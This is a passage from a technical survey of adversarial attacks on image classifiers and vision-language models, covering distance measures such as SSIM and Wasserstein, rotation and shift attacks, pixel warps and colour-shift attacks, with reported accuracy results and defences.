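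Suppose the task is to say whether the row of pixels contains an object. Flattening the row removes the object at an L2 distance of 0.73 from the original, while shifting the row keeps the object at a distance of 0.85. A model that is robust up to 0.7 may still miss the shifted object, but one that is robust up to 0.85 must report an object in the blank row. A classifier could label both rows correctly, but robustness throughout an L2 ball of any radius cannot guarantee this.

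When Tramèr and colleagues used adversarial training, networks trained with larger L∞ budgets agreed with people less often on invariance-based examples. A network trained at 0.2 also did worse than an undefended one on examples made at 0.3 or more, beyond its training budget. Rotating and shifting the training digits as well reduced the problem, but models trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

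Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this problem because the digits in the dataset are centred and straightened, and the ambiguous or altered digits that would expose it are missing. A model can therefore treat everything in a large ball around each 3 as a 3 without misclassifying any labelled 5.

L2 distance can also fail to match human judgement of similarity in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an L2 distance of 19 from the original. Random noise with the same L2 norm was imperceptible. Replacing a small object changes few pixels, so the L2 distance can be small.

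### The case for smaller budgets

One objection is that 0.3 and 0.4 are too large, since the usual budget for CIFAR-10 is only about 0.03. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an earlier paper on these examples, advised researchers to set the radius carefully.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) support this reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured the L∞ distance between each image and the nearest image of another class. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest distance was 0.212, almost seven times the usual budget. In a dataset of photographed house numbers, it was about three times the budget after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

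They also prove that if all classes lie at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is both perfectly accurate and robust to every change of size r. Such a change leaves an image at most r from its own class and at least r from every other, so the correct class is still the nearest, or at worst tied. Accuracy and robustness to small changes therefore need not conflict on such data.

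However, the measurements cover only images already in the datasets. An invariance-based example is a new image and can lie between existing ones. Training digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, so changes of up to about 0.37 would be safe if the dataset contained every possible digit. Yet Tramèr and colleagues used perturbations of 0.3 to change the labels that humans assigned. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) adds that an image can be far from every other class but even farther from the other examples of its own class. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on a finite dataset would then misclassify it.

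Bartoldson and colleagues tested their best network on CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255. Three members of their team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the network got wrong. They judged that 727 of these, or about 7 per cent of the full test set of 10,000, no longer fitted their original labels. For 39 per cent of the 727, most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the network. Excluding these 727 images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent.

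The count is only approximate because it relies on three human labellers, all from the research team. It also applies only to attacks on one very robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work showing that adversarial images made against robust networks mislead people more easily than those made against ordinary ones. A budget that nearly always preserves the class in attacks on an ordinary network may therefore do so less often as networks become more robust.

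Researchers could reduce the budget further, but this would exclude even more harmless changes, such as shifts. It would also make robustness easier to achieve without bringing the model's judgements closer to people's. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained with an L∞ budget below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than an undefended network.

Even networks that are robust to small changes judge many other images very differently from people. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) altered random noise until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90 per cent confidence. They then estimated how many independent directions such images vary in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they found about 3,060 directions out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs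 of one class. The number was lower for more robust networks, but even for the most robust of the 18 they tested, it was far higher than for the photographs. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap with human judgement, since people can also recognise a cat in a drawing or a noisy picture. Still, many of the images that networks confidently assign to a class look like noise to people.

### Structural similarity

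One proposed replacement for a norm is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which engineers developed to measure how much compression harms an image. It compares average brightness, contrast and pattern. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the formula is

SSIM(x, x′) = [2μμ′ / (μ² + μ′²)] · [2σσ′ / (σ² + σ′²)] · [s / (σσ′)],

where μ and μ′ are the mean brightnesses of the two images, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, and s is their covariance, which measures how far their pixels rise and fall together. A score of 1 means the images are identical. Programs usually compute SSIM in small windows and average the results, but the row of eight pixels can serve as a single window.

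Brightening the row gives an SSIM score of 0.97 because it changes only the mean. Adding noise scores 0.93, so SSIM distinguishes two changes that are the same size under every Lp norm. Flattening the row scores close to 0 because it removes all the contrast. Shifting the row leaves the mean and contrast unchanged but scores only 0.33, because SSIM compares each pixel with the one now in the same position.

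The studies by Sharif and colleagues suggest that SSIM captures something L2 misses. The researchers started one set of attacks from images with high SSIM and another from images with low SSIM, both at an L2 distance of 6. People scored 89 per cent on the first set and 57 per cent on the second.

Even so, SSIM failed in both directions. The slightly rotated and shifted horse had an SSIM of only 0.36 with its original, while two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, and swapping one actor's face for another's scored 0.95. Noisy copies of the original animal and the original portrait scored lower, at 0.77 and 0.87. A threshold of 0.88 would accept the different animal and the different person but reject the noisy copies.

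### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance treats brightness as a material that can move between pixels. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed it as a limit for attacks because small shifts, rotations and distortions mostly move brightness a short way. They first scale each image so that its values add up to 1. The distance is then the cost of the cheapest way to rearrange one image into the other:

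W(x, x′) = min over Π of Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ.

Here Πᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between those pixels. The amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its value in x, and the amounts arriving must add up to its value in x′.

The row has a total brightness of 2.8. Shifting the object moves the extra 0.6 in each of its two pixels by one place, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 1.2 / 2.8, or 0.43. Flattening the row gives 0.64, so the distance is correctly larger when the object disappears than when it shifts by one place. The Wasserstein distance also keeps rising as the object moves farther, to 0.86 after two pixels and 1.29 after three. The L2 distance reaches 1.2 after two pixels and stays there, because the old and new positions no longer overlap.

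But the shift still has a larger Wasserstein distance than the noise or the brightening. Those two have the same distance in this row, 0.14, just as they had equal norms. Multiplying every pixel by the same factor gives a distance of zero, because scaling the image so that its pixels add up to 1 removes the difference.

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, exploited this last flaw. They divided every pixel of the test digits by 30, which left the Wasserstein distance at zero. A model that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks then misclassified 86 per cent of the digits. Hu and colleagues corrected the definition by requiring the total brightness to stay the same. This requirement also rules out brightening the row by 0.1, though people would easily recognise the object in it.

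Searching within a Wasserstein limit is harder than searching within a norm ball, because no simple rule like clipping brings an image back inside the limit. Wong and colleagues used a fast approximation and let brightness move only within a 5-by-5 neighbourhood. With a limit of 0.1, which equals moving a tenth of the image's brightness by one pixel, their attack cut a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7 to 3 per cent. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the attack to 76 per cent.

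That defence looked stronger than it was. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the approximation returned images well inside the limit, so the attack left much of its budget unused. Hu and colleagues changed the gradient step and the projection, and their attack cut the defended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 20 per cent at a budget where the original attack had left it at 82 per cent.

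They then trained models against their stronger attack and tested them on ordinary distortions. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a mild blur rose from 35.1 per cent for a standard model to 69.5 per cent for the Wasserstein-trained model. Under a 10-degree rotation it fell from 86.6 to 81.3 per cent, and under a shift of a fifth of the image's width it fell from 93.6 to 81.7 per cent. These drops are partly because the Wasserstein-trained model was already about ten points less accurate on unaltered images. Even so, training with a distance chosen partly because it suits shifts and rotations gave little protection against them.

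Sen and colleagues included SSIM, a version of the Wasserstein distance, and a distance computed inside a neural network in their study of barely noticeable changes. None of these had a consistent value at the point where people noticed a change. Of all the measures tested, the Lp norm with p = 3 varied least, but it still varied considerably.

Combining these measures may not fix their errors. If an attacker requires both a small L2 norm and a high SSIM, the limit still excludes the shifted row, because each measure excludes it. If the attacker accepts an image that passes either test, the limit still allows every misleading image that passes one of them. Sharif and colleagues make the general point that requiring several unnecessary conditions together does not produce a necessary one, and accepting any of several insufficient conditions does not produce a sufficient one. They suggest setting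 a different threshold for each image, but without an automatic way to choose it, a person might have to check every image.

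## Rotation, translation and smooth warping

An attacker who limits the angle of a rotation and the distance of a shift has to assume that people would give the image the same label after any rotation or shift within those limits.

### Moving pixels with three parameters

Suppose the attacker rotates an image by an angle θ about its centre and then shifts it by δu pixels horizontally and δv vertically. With positions measured in pixels from the centre, the point (u, v) moves to

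u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

Engstrom and colleagues used this formula. For example, a 30° rotation moves the point (10, 0), ten pixels right of the centre, to (8.66, 5). A shift of three pixels to the right then moves it to (11.66, 5).

There is no pixel at (11.66, 5), because pixels sit at whole-number positions. Programs therefore work backwards. For each pixel of the new image, they undo the shift and the rotation to find the position it came from, and then blend the four original pixels around that position. Bilinear interpolation gives the original pixel at (a, b) the weight

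(1 − |u − a|)(1 − |v − b|),

where (u, v) is the position found. The new pixel at (12, 5), for instance, came from (10.29, −0.17). Its value is 59 per cent of the original pixel at (10, 0), 24 per cent of the one at (11, 0), 12 per cent of the one at (10, −1) and 5 per cent of the one at (11, −1). A slight change in the angle changes these weights slightly, so the loss has a slope with respect to the angle and each shift. A white-box attacker can follow that slope.

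On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a warp that moves every pixel separately has 2,048 parameters, two for each pixel. An additive perturbation has 3,072, and a rotation combined with a shift has three. With only three parameters, the attacker has far fewer images to choose from, but the changes can still be large, since a 30° rotation moves a corner pixel by nearly 12 pixels.

### Grid search, random tries and gradients

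Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations to 30° in either direction and shifts to about 10 per cent of the image's size, which is three pixels for CIFAR-10 and the MNIST handwritten digits, and 24 pixels for ImageNet. They compared the full grid search of 775 settings with two searches that needed less computation. "Worst-of-10" tried ten random settings and kept the most damaging. The gradient search ran 200 steps of projected gradient descent on the three parameters from a random start.

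| Accuracy of standard networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

These networks date from 2017 and 2018. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an attack using 200 gradient steps was about as effective as trying a single random setting, and trying ten random settings was far more effective. The random search needs only ten queries, and the attacker can choose all ten settings in advance.

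Gradient search fails because of the shape of the loss. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the rotation angle and horizontal shift, they found many low peaks where the search can get stuck. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the slope gives the attacker little guidance. The angles that fool a network also do not form one continuous range, so a network may misclassify an image at one angle and classify it correctly a few degrees further on.

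Additive attacks largely avoid this problem, since the peaks that Mądry and colleagues reached were nearly equal in height. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the uneven loss is such an obstacle because rotation and translation have so few parameters. One plausible reason is that a search over thousands of pixel values can usually find some direction that still increases the loss, while a search over three parameters quickly runs out of directions to try.

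A researcher who tests a defence with gradients alone can therefore badly overestimate its robustness. In the study's worst case, an MNIST network adversarially trained with L∞ perturbations kept 81.2 per cent accuracy under gradient search but only 1.2 per cent under grid search.

Even grid search gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a transformation between two grid points may fool the network. The angles in this grid were 2° apart. The shifts were 1.5 pixels apart on the small images and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet, where a finer grid might have found many more errors.

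Rotation lowered accuracy more than shifting did on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 66.2 per cent under the worst shift alone and 24.7 per cent under the worst rotation alone. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, combining the two lowered accuracy by slightly less than the sum of their separate effects. On MNIST, the combination lowered accuracy by 73 points, almost twice the sum of 38, so many digits that were classified correctly under either change alone were misclassified when the two were combined.

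### Filling the edges

Rotating or shifting an image moves part of it out of the frame and leaves gaps at the edges, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black. Their networks might therefore have failed only because part of the object was missing. To test this, they placed each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing could move out of view, and trained new networks on these images. Grid search still cut accuracy to 6.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 15.4 per cent on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is about half of what it was without the canvas, so missing content cannot be the main cause of the errors.

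How the attacker fills the gaps does matter, however. Engstrom and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on randomly rotated and shifted images with black edges. It kept 59.9 per cent accuracy under a grid search that also used black edges, but only 40.6 per cent when the attack filled the gaps by mirroring the picture at its border. Networks trained on both kinds of edge did nearly as well against each kind as networks trained only on that kind. A threat model should therefore specify the rule for filling gaps as part of the transformation.

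Research on shifts alone has run into the same issue. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that making the same imperceptible change to every image fooled the networks of the time in 30 per cent of cases. Some researchers responded by designing networks that give the same output after any cyclic shift, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. Real cameras do not produce cyclic shifts, so Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated a slight turn of the camera instead. A one-pixel shift of this kind still fooled the specially designed networks 11 per cent of the time. It also significantly changed the representation that two leading vision models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, computed for about 40 per cent of test images. With a remedy that Shifman and Weiss propose, one-pixel shifts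 fooled such models less than 5 per cent of the time, while accuracy fell by about 1 per cent.

*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests vision transformers with a grid of 169 cyclic shifts of up to six pixels along each axis. The worst shift reduced the accuracy of a very small ordinary model by 25 per cent and that of a larger one by 14 per cent, in relative terms. Versions redesigned to handle shifts of any fraction of a pixel lost 2 per cent or less. Another design, built to handle only whole-pixel shifts, kept its accuracy on a whole-pixel grid but lost a little on a half-pixel grid, a weakness that testing on the coarser grid alone would miss.

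### Networks trained against small pixel changes

Adversarial training with L∞ perturbations gave no consistent protection against rotation and shifting. On MNIST it reduced accuracy under grid search from 26.0 to 1.2 per cent, and under shifts alone from 89.8 to 34.1 per cent. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy under attack slightly, from 2.8 to 6.0 per cent, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points.

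There was little reason to expect L∞ training to protect against rotation. A small rotation can change the pixels along an object's outline by most of the brightness range, far more than L∞ training allows. This training teaches a network to ignore small changes in each pixel's brightness, but rotation moves strong edges to new positions.

Engstrom and colleagues also combined the two attacks by rotating and shifting each image and then adding an L∞ perturbation. Together, the attacks reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate reductions, so a defender has to prepare for both.

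### Training on the worst of ten, and voting

The obvious defence is to rotate and shift the training images at random. Engstrom and colleagues compared this with a stronger version based on their worst-of-10 search. Each time an image comes up in training, the program draws ten random combinations of rotation and shift, runs the network on all ten and trains on the one with the highest loss. This makes training about six times as long. A full grid search for every image would approximate the worst case better, but would make training hundreds of times as long.

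They also tried voting, which requires no change to training. The program makes several copies of the incoming image, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5 per cent, and returns the label that the network gives most often. If only a few combinations of rotation and shift fool the network, most of the copies should avoid them.

| Accuracy under grid search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
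|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst-of-10 training with voting | 97.0% | 77.3% | 56.5% |

Training on random rotations and shifts was nearly enough to resist the attack on MNIST. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten. Worst-of-10 training raised ImageNet accuracy under attack by 21 points and kept accuracy on unaltered images at about 76 per cent. Worst-of-10 training with voting reached 98.5 per cent accuracy under attack on MNIST and 81.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 when the training range was wider than the attack's, with rotations of up to 40° and shifts of up to about 13 per cent.

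Voting helps only if the network can already recognise slightly rotated images. With the standard MNIST network, it lowered accuracy under attack from 26.0 to 18.8 per cent. With the standard CIFAR-10 network, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.6 to 80.4 per cent, because the network misclassified many of the rotated copies.

### Measuring the smallest transformation that works

An attacker can also look for the smallest rotation or shift that changes the label, much as Carlini and Wagner did with additive perturbations. Fawzi and Frossard did this in *Manitest* (2015), two years before the grid searches. Engstrom and colleagues credit them with first observing that small rotations and shifts fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

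To find the smallest transformation, one needs a common scale for angles, shifts and changes of size. The L2 distance won't do, because it stops growing once an object no longer overlaps its old position. Fawzi and Frossard instead transform the image gradually, add up the L2 changes over many tiny steps, and take the shortest such path. This is called the geodesic distance, and it continues to grow as the object moves away. Writing x_τ for the image after transformation τ, and d(e, τ) for the geodesic distance from no transformation to τ, they give each image the score

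Δ(x) = min over τ of d(e, τ) / ‖x‖₂, such that F(x_τ) ≠ F(x).

A higher score means that the classifier tolerates larger transformations of that image.

To compute the score, the program lays a grid over the possible transformations and visits the points in order of their distance from the unaltered image, stopping at the first one where the label changes. The method needs no gradients, so it can't get stuck at a low peak in the loss, and it works on any classifier. But the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and Fawzi and Frossard intended it for transformations with at most about six. The warps with 2,048 parameters have far too many for this method.

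They found that accuracy and tolerance can differ widely. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network reduced its test error only from 25.0 to 22.7 per cent but raised its average score sharply. Even so, for images with an average score or lower, the smallest combination of shift, rotation and rescaling that changed the three-layer network's answer was hardly perceptible. On MNIST, a support vector machine trained with added transformed digits scored higher than a convolutional network trained without them, although convolutional networks are designed to tolerate shifts.

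ManiFool, which Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard published in 2018, also measures geodesic distance but searches with gradients. Engstrom and colleagues doubt that it comes close to the true minimum, because gradients did badly in their own tests. They also find geodesic distance harder to interpret than a rotation angle and a shift in pixels. If a threat model limits rotation to 30°, for example, readers can see immediately what the attacker may do.

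### Warping every pixel

A warp can move different parts of an image in different directions. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduces stAdv, an attack that uses such warps. The attacker chooses a flow field w, which holds one small arrow (Δu, Δv) for each pixel of the new image. The arrow points from that pixel to the place in the original where it gets its value, which is computed by bilinear interpolation, as for rotation. The attack adds nothing to pixel values, so it tends not to produce the grain that additive attacks leave.

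If every arrow could point anywhere, the attacker could scramble the picture. Xiao and colleagues discourage this with a penalty on neighbouring pixels that move differently:

S(w) = Σ over pixels p, Σ over neighbours q of p, √[(Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²].

The attack then minimises

f(x′) + τ · S(w).

Here f is Carlini and Wagner's substitute for the condition on the label, and τ is the weight of the penalty (0.05 in most of the experiments). Xiao and colleagues minimise the sum with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser. Following gradients works for this attack, which has thousands of parameters, but fails for rotation.

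The penalty measures how unevenly the image moves. Shifting the whole image by ten pixels adds no penalty, because all the arrows are equal. Rotating it by 30° adds about half a pixel for each pair of neighbouring pixels. Stretching one small region while its surroundings stay still adds a large penalty. In the attack's warps, the arrows were usually longest along the edges of the main object. When the attack made a network label a photograph of a mountain bike as a goldfish, a dog or a cat, nearly 90 per cent of the movement was on the bike.

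Xiao and colleagues chose a target label for each image and had full access to the networks. Their attack succeeded at least 99.95 per cent of the time on three MNIST networks, and 99.6 and 98.8 per cent of the time on two CIFAR-10 networks, one of which had about a hundred times as many parameters as the other. The penalty discourages distortion but sets no limit on it, so the attack can distort a difficult image as much as necessary. Readers therefore cannot convert these success rates into a robust accuracy at a stated limit.

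The evidence that people don't notice the warps comes from a study with 93 online participants. In each trial, a participant saw a photograph and its warped version side by side for two seconds, then chose the more realistic one. Participants chose the warped version in 47 per cent of 2,740 judgements, close to the 50 per cent expected if they could not tell the two apart. People given more time might do better. The study used fairly large photographs, 299 by 299 pixels, and did not cover the small MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, where a warp has fewer pixels over which to spread a change.

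Xiao and colleagues tested defended networks on those small images. They used three kinds of adversarial training, including the multi-step training of Mądry and colleagues, with L∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Success rate against defended networks | Fast gradient sign | Carlini–Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 to 9.0% | 0.9 to 4.6% | 28.1 to 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.7 to 22.8% | 7.6 to 21.4% | 29.6 to 49.2% |

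The comparison favours stAdv because Xiao and colleagues held the other two attacks to the L∞ budget that the networks had trained on, but set no hard limit on stAdv. They also did not check whether people would still accept the warped images made against defended networks, which may have needed larger distortions. Still, the results show that networks trained against additive perturbations remain vulnerable to warps, as well as to rotations.

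A blur that replaces each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 block restored the correct label for 45 to 50 per cent of the warped CIFAR-10 images. But when Xiao and colleagues included the blur in the network they were attacking, stAdv again succeeded almost every time.

### When a rotation or shift changes the right answer

All these attacks rely on the correct label staying the same after the transformation, but a 6 rotated by 180° looks like a 9. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), a study of rotated text, gives the general rule that a half turn reverses the order of the characters and rotates each one. The number 86 therefore becomes 98, and a model that outputs 98 for the rotated image is correct.

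The 30° limit seems to keep digits recognisable. The best MNIST network of Engstrom and colleagues gave the correct label at all 775 settings for about 98 per cent of the test digits. No classifier could have done this if rotated and shifted digits of one class often looked like digits of another. The best defended networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were right at every setting much less often, so the same argument is weaker for those datasets. But people are unlikely to mistake a horse for another animal because the picture is tilted by 30°.

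Object recognition is an easy case because position rarely affects the label. However, some questions that vision-language models answer about an image are about position. Suppose an object two pixels wide sits in the middle of a row of eight, and someone asks whether it is in the centre. After a shift of one pixel to the right, the object lies entirely in the right half, and the correct answer changes from yes to no. With a cyclic shift, an object cut off at the right-hand edge reappears on the left, where it becomes the leftmost thing in the picture.

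*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) separated questions whose answers depend on orientation, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, from questions whose answers do not, such as whether a man is wearing a grey suit. The study used a language model to pick out the first kind, then rotated the images in steps of 30° through the full circle. The vision-language model changed its answers much more often on the orientation-dependent questions, as it should, but it also changed a considerable number of answers to the others. The instability is therefore partly real error, but a study that does not separate the two kinds of question will overstate how much.

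### Vision-language models under shifts, padding and rotation

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, measured how often such changes alter a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about images. They shifted each image cyclically left or right by up to 16 pixels, padded or cropped it by up to 16 pixels on every side, and rotated it by 30° in each direction. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of altered images on which the answer changed. The second is the share of original images for which at least one setting changed the answer.

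| Model | Shift (8 settings) | Padding or cropping (8 settings) | Rotation (2 settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.2% / 16.8% | 6.5% / 16.9% | 12.2% / 16.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.7% / 22.9% | 10.2% / 24.9% | 17.3% / 23.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.5% / 35.5% | 15.4% / 38.4% | 25.9% / 34.1% |

The second figure is more relevant to an attacker, who can try every setting and keep one that works. Two rotations were about as effective as eight shifts. The larger Gemma model was more accurate than the smaller one on unaltered images (53 against 47 per cent), but its answers changed more often. The Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were no steadier overall than the one with 2 billion. For Qwen3-VL-2B, at least one alteration changed the answer on 37.6 per cent of images, but the alterations included printing misleading text on the image, which is a different kind of attack.

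Some changed answers are corrections rather than new errors. Shifts turned 694 of Qwen3-VL-2B's correct answers into wrong ones, but also turned 618 wrong answers into correct ones. If we count only cases where the model was right about the original image, shifts led to an error in 4 per cent of trials and rotations in 9 per cent. An attacker could still use these errors, but they are less frequent than the table suggests.

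Wani and colleagues describe the transformations as preserving meaning, though they concede in an appendix that questions about spatial relations are a partial exception. They did not report how often answers changed for each type of question. As a check, they took 100 images from another dataset and applied distortions that cannot move anything in the scene. Blurring changed 8.0 per cent of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers and image compression changed 7.4 per cent, so the model is unstable even when the layout stays fixed. This check does not show how many of the changed answers under rotation were legitimate. Rotation can alter spatial relations the most, and it had the highest rate of changed answers.

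They also looked for changes inside the model that don't show in its answers. Rotating an image moved Qwen3-VL-2B's internal representation of it by an average of 8.8 per cent of the typical distance between the representations of two unrelated images, and shifting the image moved it by 4.1 per cent. These movements are small, so the many changed answers suggest that the model was already close to undecided on some questions.

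Commercial models of the previous generation were about as easy to disturb. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 560 images with nearly the same shifts and rotations. At least one shift changed GPT-4o's answer on 19 per cent of images and Gemini's on 17 per cent. At least one rotation changed GPT-4o's answer on 15 per cent and Gemini's on 16 per cent. A cyclic shift of two pixels changed a small open model's answer on whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies.

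For more recent commercial models, the closest measurement is of changes in exposure, the overall lightness of a photograph. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* that slight changes in exposure altered 9.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers and 21.7 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's on a set of science questions. They also tested small rotations, but only on open models and medical images.

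## Changes of colour

Rotations and warps move pixels but largely keep their colours. An attacker can instead leave every pixel in place and change the colours with one rule for the whole image.

### Why one rule can make large changes

In the earlier row of eight pixels, which shows a bright object (0.8) on a dark background (0.2), a rule that depends only on a pixel's value must treat all six background pixels alike and both object pixels alike. If the rule turns 0.2 into 0.4 and 0.8 into 0.6, every pixel changes by 0.2, more than six times the usual budget of 8/255. The object still covers the same two pixels and has the same edges, and only the contrast is lower. An additive perturbation of the same size could give every background pixel a different value, making the row look grainy.

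A single rule can still ruin a picture. If it turns both 0.2 and 0.8 into the same grey, the object disappears. In a photograph, it might turn two similar shades into very different colours and create new edges. The attacker therefore has to limit the rule, and which changes a limit allows depends on how the colours are described.

### RGB, HSV and CIELUV

Most classifiers take images in RGB, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel. RGB does not separate lightness from colour, so darkening a pixel usually changes all three numbers. The distance between two colours in RGB also corresponds only weakly to how different they look.

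HSV describes the same colours by hue, saturation and value. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, running from red at 0 through green at 1/3 and blue at 2/3 back to red at 1. Saturation runs from 0 for grey to 1 for the most vivid colour. Value is the largest of the three RGB numbers.

CIELUV has one number for lightness (L) and two (U and V) that together determine hue and colourfulness. Its designers spaced colours so that the straight-line distance between any two roughly matches how different they look.

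A vivid red pixel with a value of 0.8 is (0.8, 0, 0) in RGB and (0, 1, 0.8) in HSV. Shifting its hue by a third gives (1/3, 1, 0.8) in HSV, which is (0, 0.8, 0) in RGB, a green. The L∞ change is 0.8, about 25 times 8/255. The same shift turns a pale pink, (0.8, 0.6, 0.6), into a pale green, (0.6, 0.8, 0.6), a change of only 0.2, and leaves a grey pixel unchanged. A hue shift never changes a channel by more than the gap between the pixel's largest and smallest channels.

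A hue shift can nearly double a pixel's lightness while its value stays fixed. A standard formula for converting images to greyscale weights red by 0.299 and green by 0.587, so the red pixel becomes a grey of 0.24 and the green one a grey of 0.47.

### Two numbers and a random search

Hosseini and Poovendran shift the hue of every pixel by the same amount, δ_H, and the saturation by the same amount, δ_S:

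x*_H = (x_H + δ_H) mod 1
x*_S = x_S + δ_S, clipped to between 0 and 1
x*_V = x_V.

The attack uses one colour shift for the whole image because separate random shifts for each pixel would produce visible noise. Large changes in saturation make an image grey or garish, so the search tries small ones first. The search makes at most N = 1,000 tries and runs as follows.

1. On try i, counting from 0, draw δ_H at random between 0 and 1.
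2. Draw δ_S at random between −i/N and i/N.
3. Shift the image and run the model on it. Stop if the label has changed.

The search needs only the model's final label. On the first try δ_S is zero, so only the hue changes, and this one random change fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on more than 14 per cent of images.

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under colour shifts |
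|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues' L∞-trained model | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images too | 89.9% | 69.1% |

L∞ training gave almost no protection. Training on random colour shifts restored most of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about four points. Hosseini and Poovendran warn that such a network has probably not learned to recognise shapes in general and is likely to remain vulnerable to other kinds of change.

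With only two parameters, the attacker has little control over which wrong label the model gives. Targeted attacks succeeded 35.4 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) tried targeted attacks with the same method on ImageNet, and only 1.2 per cent succeeded.

### Functional attacks

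Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, generalise the idea. Instead of adding a separate δᵢ to each feature xᵢ, a functional attack applies one function f to all of them:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

For images, xᵢ is the colour of pixel i. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack is the special case f(h, s, v) = (h + δ_H, s + δ_S, v), apart from the wrapping and clipping. Laidlaw and Feizi's own attack, ReColorAdv, allows a much more flexible f but puts two limits on it.

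The first is a limit on size: f may move a colour by at most ε along each axis of the colour space. They set ε to 0.1 in RGB, about 25 brightness steps out of 255, and to 0.06 of each axis's range in CIELUV. The second is a limit on smoothness, which requires similar colours to change in similar ways:

if ‖c − c′‖ ≤ r, then ‖(f(c) − c) − (f(c′) − c′)‖ ≤ ε_smooth.

If green pixels become lighter, for example, yellow-green ones should too. Laidlaw and Feizi considered the simpler condition that f must map similar colours to similar colours, but rejected it because a function that turns every colour into the same grey would satisfy it.

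To search over functions, the attack lays a grid of points through the colour space and stores a new colour for each point. A pixel's colour usually falls between grid points, so the attack blends the new colours of the eight points around it, much as bilinear interpolation blends four pixels after a rotation. In greyscale, it would blend only two. If the grid points at 0.4 and 0.5 have new values of 0.46 and 0.52, a pixel at 0.43 changes to 0.7 × 0.46 + 0.3 × 0.52 = 0.478.

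The attack then minimises

L_adv(f, x) + λ · L_smooth(f).

L_adv measures how far the correct label's score exceeds the highest score among the other labels, and it is zero once the correct label no longer scores highest. L_smooth adds up the differences between the changes at neighbouring grid points, much as stAdv's penalty does for neighbouring pixels. After each gradient step, the attack clips any colour change that exceeds the limit. It takes 300 steps and keeps the result with the lowest loss.

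The attack strictly limits the size of the change but only penalises unevenness (with λ = 0.05). Its grid has 25 points along each RGB axis, which gives 15,625 points and 46,875 adjustable numbers, about 15 times as many as there are values in a CIFAR-10 image. On such a small image, requiring a single function does little by itself to keep the change uniform, so uniformity depends heavily on the smoothness penalty.

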